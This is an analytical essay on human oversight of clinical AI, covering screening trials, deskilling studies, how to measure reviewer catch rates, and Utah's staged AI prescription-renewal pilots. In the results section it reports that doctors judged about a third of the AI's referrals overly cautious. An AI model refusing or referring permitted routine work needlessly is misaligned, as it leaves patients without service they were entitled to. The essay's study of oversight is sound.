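MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of people and AI can outperform people without AI. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show whether that radiologist is necessary. The task also differs from signing off prepared prescriptions. The AI marked a place on an image, which a radiologist can inspect in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis or a treatment plan can take as much thought as producing one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped in screening but not in the GPT-4 trial, though nobody has tested it.

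Another trial, AITIC, went further and delegated part of the task, letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. The rate at which women were called back for more tests also rose, by 14.8%, and failed the trial's test of being no worse than before. Because the detection rate counts only cancers that were found, judging the AI's solo decisions requires counting the cancers that later appear in women it cleared.

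### Review after two years of routine use

Trials last a limited time, and everyone in them knows they are being watched. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) instead followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Meanwhile, each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

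The fall in the rejection rate could mean that doctors learned the AI was usually right, or that automation bias set in under a heavier workload. The rate alone can't show which. Follow-up scans help a little. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original overrides were presumably mistakes, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime. Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots the AI flagged and others almost none. A service's average catch rate may therefore combine reviewers who are worth their cost with others who aren't.

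### Whether people lose the skill to check

Review also depends on the reviewer staying competent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for skill loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. Once the centres had the AI, the examination date determined whether it was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done with the AI off in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the examinations in both periods.

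In examinations done without AI, the share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. With the AI on, the share was 25.3%, which is better than the doctors' later unaided rate but no better than their earlier one. If the decline is real, randomised trials that compare AI with the same doctors working unaided may overstate its benefit, because using AI has already made those doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

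There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors averaging 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra procedures mainly to a suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. That could have changed the mix of patients, though the decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any loss was mostly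 in smaller growths.

A longer study found no decline in unaided detection. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who had already been good at unaided detection improved. The study team included developers of the AI system. I give more weight to its three years than to the Polish study's three months, but neither study is conclusive, and Budzyń and colleagues now describe the Polish one as hypothesis-generating.

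van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it will need when the AI fails. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

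Having staff who are out of practice adds less to the reversal cost *R* than having no staff left to do the task. Suppose a year of relying on the AI doubled the staff's serious errors from 50 to 100 a year. A faulty AI makes 400 a year, so even allowing for its savings, the service should take the task back unless staff errors had risen above 300 a year. Even if the doubling lasted ten years, it would add 500 QALYs to *R*, below the 920 at which waiting becomes the better choice. If nobody were left to do the work, each year of rebuilding would add 250 QALYs.

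Trainees are a harder problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", where the AI does the work through which a beginner would have learned. Experienced doctors might regain a skill with practice, but if younger staff never learn it, nobody will be left to teach them once the older doctors retire. Human review alone doesn't prevent these problems. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still performing colonoscopies themselves. Staff kept in reserve for emergencies would therefore have to do some cases entirely without the AI.

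### The case for keeping reviewers

Defenders of review can accept most of this and still want it, because catching errors is only part of what a reviewer does.

A human reviewer gives the patient someone who must answer for the decision. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service has already received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites. But this accountability is useful only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one, so a reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones mainly takes the blame.

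Reviewers may also catch the worst errors even if they miss most of the others. Suppose a tenth of the AI's serious errors are extreme, such as a dose ten times too high, and these cause half the total harm. Reviewers who caught 95% of those and 40% of the rest would catch only 46% of the errors but prevent about 68% of the harm, just under the 69% threshold. This seems a strong argument for review, though a simple program that blocks impossible doses might do the same job for much less than £10 a case.

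The argument I find most persuasive is that reviewers produce data on how often the AI makes serious errors. Even if they caught only a fifth of these errors, they would find about seven a month from a faulty AI and only four a year from a sound one, so anyone who kept count would soon see the difference. Reviewers can therefore expose a fault that is harming thousands of patients even if they miss too many errors to protect individual patients.

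Reviewing a sample of cases can be enough for this. Suppose the service delegates the task but has people review a random tenth of cases, which loses 4 QALYs a year, and they catch half of the serious errors in that sample. In three months they would find about five errors from a faulty AI, compared with about one a year from a sound one. If the service then took the task back, the expected gain would be about 108 QALYs a year, leaving aside false alarms. That is more than the expected gain from either full delegation without checks or full review at an 80% catch rate. The calculation fails if the reviewers can't recognise the fault. Utah's draft law would not count checking a sample as meaningful review. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect each patient, but it would be a pity if the rule discouraged sampling as a way to find faults.

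### Measuring the catch rate in service

The share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch in their ordinary work, *q*, is still unknown, but a service could measure it by planting errors. It would alter a few of the AI's outputs, for instance by restoring a drug that a hospital doctor had stopped, and record how often reviewers noticed. Planting about 330 errors, or one in every 300 cases for a year, would be enough to estimate *q* to within five percentage points.

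The service would need a reliable way to withdraw planted errors that reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 69% of them, they would miss about 100, twice the number of serious errors that staff make in a year. Any that went on to affect real cases could do more harm than the experiment was worth. Running part of the test on copies of old cases would be safer, provided reviewers couldn't tell. Planted errors would also be about 15 times as common as a sound AI's real ones, which might keep reviewers unusually alert. They should include the kind that a faulty AI would make, with complete and plausible paperwork, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss these.

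An evaluation could give the same cases to the AI alone, to staff alone and to staff with the AI, and have independent experts judge the results. This would also show how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, which can't be measured with planted errors. Sánchez proposes tracking override rates and unaided performance as safety indicators, but acknowledges that both still need testing. Override rates would be much easier to interpret alongside the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the override rate falls from 30% to 12% while reviewers still catch planted errors, they have probably learned when to trust the AI.

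People who favour different decision rules could still agree in advance on what a given catch rate would mean. In the invented case, expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all favour review over full delegation or human work alone if the catch rate were above about 73% in both states. Below 40%, none of them would choose review. The mammogram readers' scores of 20% to 46% are mostly below 40%, but they came from a simulated AI that was wrong almost a third of the time. There seems to be no comparable figure for a clinical service where the AI is nearly always right.

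## Does staged permission resolve the disagreement?

If nobody can predict how often an AI will fail or how many of its errors reviewers will catch, one compromise is to give it a little authority, measure the results, and give it more only if the results are good. The fullest public test of this is Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals. Seven months after the pilot began, doctors were still approving every renewal, so Utah had not yet delegated anything in the sense used here.

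### What Utah agreed to

In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed in October 2025, Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the service for 12 months, with one possible extension. The AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 permitted drugs range from vitamin C and melatonin to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding.

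A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It must refer the case to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing problems. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor.

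| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | AI's approval rate, agreement with doctors, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

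Delegation begins at phase two, but none of the benchmarks has a pass mark, so the agreement doesn't say how often doctors must agree with the AI before that phase can start. Either side may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan to correct the failure and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But no error rate or injury automatically stops the pilot.

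### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also argued that refills are not clerical work, because someone has to check that the dose is still right, the drug still works, and no side effect or interaction has appeared.

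The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied in the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

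This was a good answer about phase one, but the board was worried about what would follow. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) made the same complaint in May, arguing that designs like this replace continuous human review with occasional review. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The state did give ground on details. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital letter stopping a drug. The office compared three options:

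- Require either the record or a free telehealth appointment.
- Recommend both, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the second option. It noted that, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. It also pointed out that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without a doctor's approval or a full record. But it conceded that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that the record matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

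The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and have current laboratory results on file. Patients taking these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. Renewing chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would require a recent blood test. These changes seem sensible, but they weaken the office's main argument for the softer rule, that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most.

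The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause from its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". A cap on damages, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, would no longer apply to renewals.

According to the memorandum, the concerns about particular drugs came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and the office found the liability problem by reading the terms itself. Both could be found without results from phase one, which is a reason to list failure modes before the first patient arrives and to show the list to people who oppose the pilot.

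### Results so far

The published results cover the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

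The reported figures are all percentages, without case counts. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, states that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and no disagreement between doctors and the AI carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to deceive the system might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit belong to later phases.

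The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state was holding it back, which would be to the state's credit. Fierce Healthcare describes a phase two in which the company checks only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a doctor to check every case in that phase. The director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed, or Fierce Healthcare may have confused two phases. The first 12 months ended in late October 2026, and it isn't clear whether the state extended the pilot.

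### Later agreements

Utah's next agreement fixed one of the defects. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or controlled substances such as benzodiazepines. It must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions (at most four disagreements) and then more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

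Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both miss Legion's 98% target, although Legion has a narrower task and may count agreement differently. Doctors might miss it too, since the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that is also true of psychiatric renewals, the target partly rewards a company for finding reviewers who seldom object.

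In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments. *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that patients must have mild-to-moderate acne.

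| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Examine patients and start acne treatment |
| Numerical pass marks | None in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | Not reported |
| Likely harm from a bad error | Can be fatal | Can be fatal | Usually mild |

Nolla's AI has the widest authority of the three, but probably the least dangerous task. A patient can easily stop using an acne cream that doesn't suit them, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban can kill. If the state wants to learn how AI prescribes without supervision, acne looks like a better place to start than a list of drugs that includes apixaban.

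It is less reassuring that Utah approved AI for first prescriptions while its renewal pilot was, by the last detailed account, still in phase one. Progress within each agreement is supposed to depend on results, but the decision to approve the next agreement apparently did not. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

Other authorities are considering similar approaches. In September 2026 the UK's National Commission on AI in healthcare proposed authorising clinical AI in stages, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has discussed judging it by competency. One of the long-term models in Utah's slides combines the two ideas. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the AI would complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

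Unlike Utah's phases, a competency test could let examiners choose the cases. They could include 50 patients with failing kidneys, while the first 250 people to use a renewal service might include none. But the stages of real use would still have to measure how often such patients turn up and what they leave out when nobody prompts them, because a test of chosen cases can't show either.

### What the AI should be compared with

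Utah's main benchmark compares the AI with a doctor who reads the information the AI has collected. A health technology assessment would instead compare the service with what would have happened to the patient without it. A busy doctor might have approved the request after barely reading it, a pharmacist might have given an emergency supply, or the patient might have run out of tablets. The AI could be worse than a careful doctor and still better than any of these alternatives.

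The office makes this argument itself, but the pilot has no comparison group to test it. Both the office and Doctronic cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but he included people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals don't help them.

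A randomised trial would give a much better answer. The state could offer the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then compare hospital visits, serious drug errors and days without medicine between the two halves. It could do this in phase one, without giving the AI any more authority.

### Whether agreement measures harm

If a patient forgets to mention that a hospital has just stopped one of their drugs, the AI and the reviewing doctor see the same incomplete answers and both approve the renewal, which is recorded as a success in the pilot. Comparing their decisions can reveal bad reasoning about the information they were given, but not that a fact was missing from it.

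The same AI could score 85%, 91% or 97% agreement, also depending on how the state counts. A second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the 91%. The rise to 97% implies that the second doctor approved about two thirds of the disputed renewals. If that doctor had read every case and questioned 9% overall, like the first, only about 85% of renewals would have had both doctors' approval.

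The office's risk ratings are more useful because they separate a missing routine blood test from a dangerous interaction. However, they cover only the cases where a doctor noticed something. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who collapses at home may never connect the collapse with a renewal. Following up every patient in the first two phases would take 1,250 phone calls or record checks, which seems like little work for what it would reveal.

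### Whether the phases can reveal rare errors

Suppose the AI has the same error rates and 10% chance of a fault as in the invented case. Suppose also that each of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases has one renewal, and that the doctors find no serious error.

| Share of serious errors doctors can recognise | Chance that they find none if the AI is faulty | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
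|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 37% | 4% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

Even doctors who recognise only a fifth of the serious errors would provide useful evidence, which is more than the pilot's critics might expect. But if the errors come from information that neither the AI nor the doctor can see, finding no serious errors would provide no useful evidence, so the argument over health records matters more than the number of patients.

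The evidence is weakest when delegation begins. A faulty AI has a 37% chance of making no serious errors among the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error can't rule out a serious error rate of 120 per 10,000.

The benchmarks also pool very different drugs. The list has about 190, so 1,250 patients would average fewer than seven per drug, and the most dangerous drugs may have none. An AI could therefore pass based on its results with drugs such as vitamins and antihistamines. Requiring separate results for the riskiest classes, with a longer first phase for each, would solve much of this problem.

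In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals. Even if they recognise every serious error they see, on average 10 to 20 will have happened for each one they find. A busier service would find its first error sooner, but just as many would have happened by then. Random sampling makes sense for vitamins, but the state could keep checking every renewal for blood thinners, which would add little work if they are a small share of the total.

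### When to stop, and whether Utah can go back

Utah can cancel the pilot whenever it likes, but officials would have to decide after an injury whether it was bad enough to justify doing so. Fixed stop criteria, of the kind proposed for NICE's conditional recommendations, would settle that question in advance. The state could, for instance, return the service to phase one after any death or hospital admission that an independent doctor traces to a renewal, or after two serious errors in the same class of drug.

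Changes to the software need a rule too. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many referrals too cautious. If the AI approved all of those, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. Nothing in the agreement restarts the count of 250 patients after such a change, even though the added cases would be ones the earlier version declined to decide. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, warned of this kind of "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state's slides now list her as a member of the advisory group.

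The design's best feature is that the pilot is easy to reverse. Doctors and pharmacists in Utah still handle ordinary renewals, so ending the pilot now would inconvenience some patients but do little lasting damage. On the option-value argument, that makes a small pilot easy to defend even if the AI's error rate is quite uncertain. The pilot starts close to an "only in research" verdict. But phase three has no limit on patient numbers, so the pilot would end as something more like approval with research, and by then some clinics might have stopped handling renewals themselves. Capping patient numbers until the results of the independent evaluation are reported would keep the pilot easy to reverse.

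### What more data could settle

The board believes that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and the office believes that many ordinary refills don't get one. This is a factual disagreement, and the office admits there is little precise national data on how closely doctors review refills. An audit of a few thousand ordinary renewals in Utah could show how often doctors catch a real problem, and it might do more to resolve the disagreement than another thousand AI renewals.

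The dispute about health records can also be tested. When a patient agrees to share the record, the AI could first decide without it and then decide again with it. If one decision in 1,000 changes, the office's softer rule looks reasonable, at least if the patients who decline are similar to those who agree. If one in 20 changes, and some of the changes are serious, the board was right to worry.

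Other complaints are not about the error rate. The Utah Medical Board thinks the state should have consulted it before the launch, and a perfect safety record would not show that the state was right to leave it out. The board's minutes record its chair asking whether it had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The two have since set one up. Federal authority is just as unsettled. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

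The office and the board also disagree about who should bear the risk of learning from the pilot. The office accepts some remaining risk to patients partly because the pilot will produce useful evidence, while the board wants medical professionals to satisfy themselves about safety first. Consent helps, since patients know they are dealing with an AI and can ask for a doctor, but few could judge what the AI might miss because it doesn't have their records.

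The working group could at least find out how much of the disagreement is about evidence. Before phase two, each side could write down the result that would change its mind, such as a rate of serious harm compared with ordinary renewals. If the board would still object to an AI that caused a tenth of the harm, or the state would continue with one that caused twice as much, the remaining phases can't resolve the disagreement, and the legislature will have to decide who has the final say.
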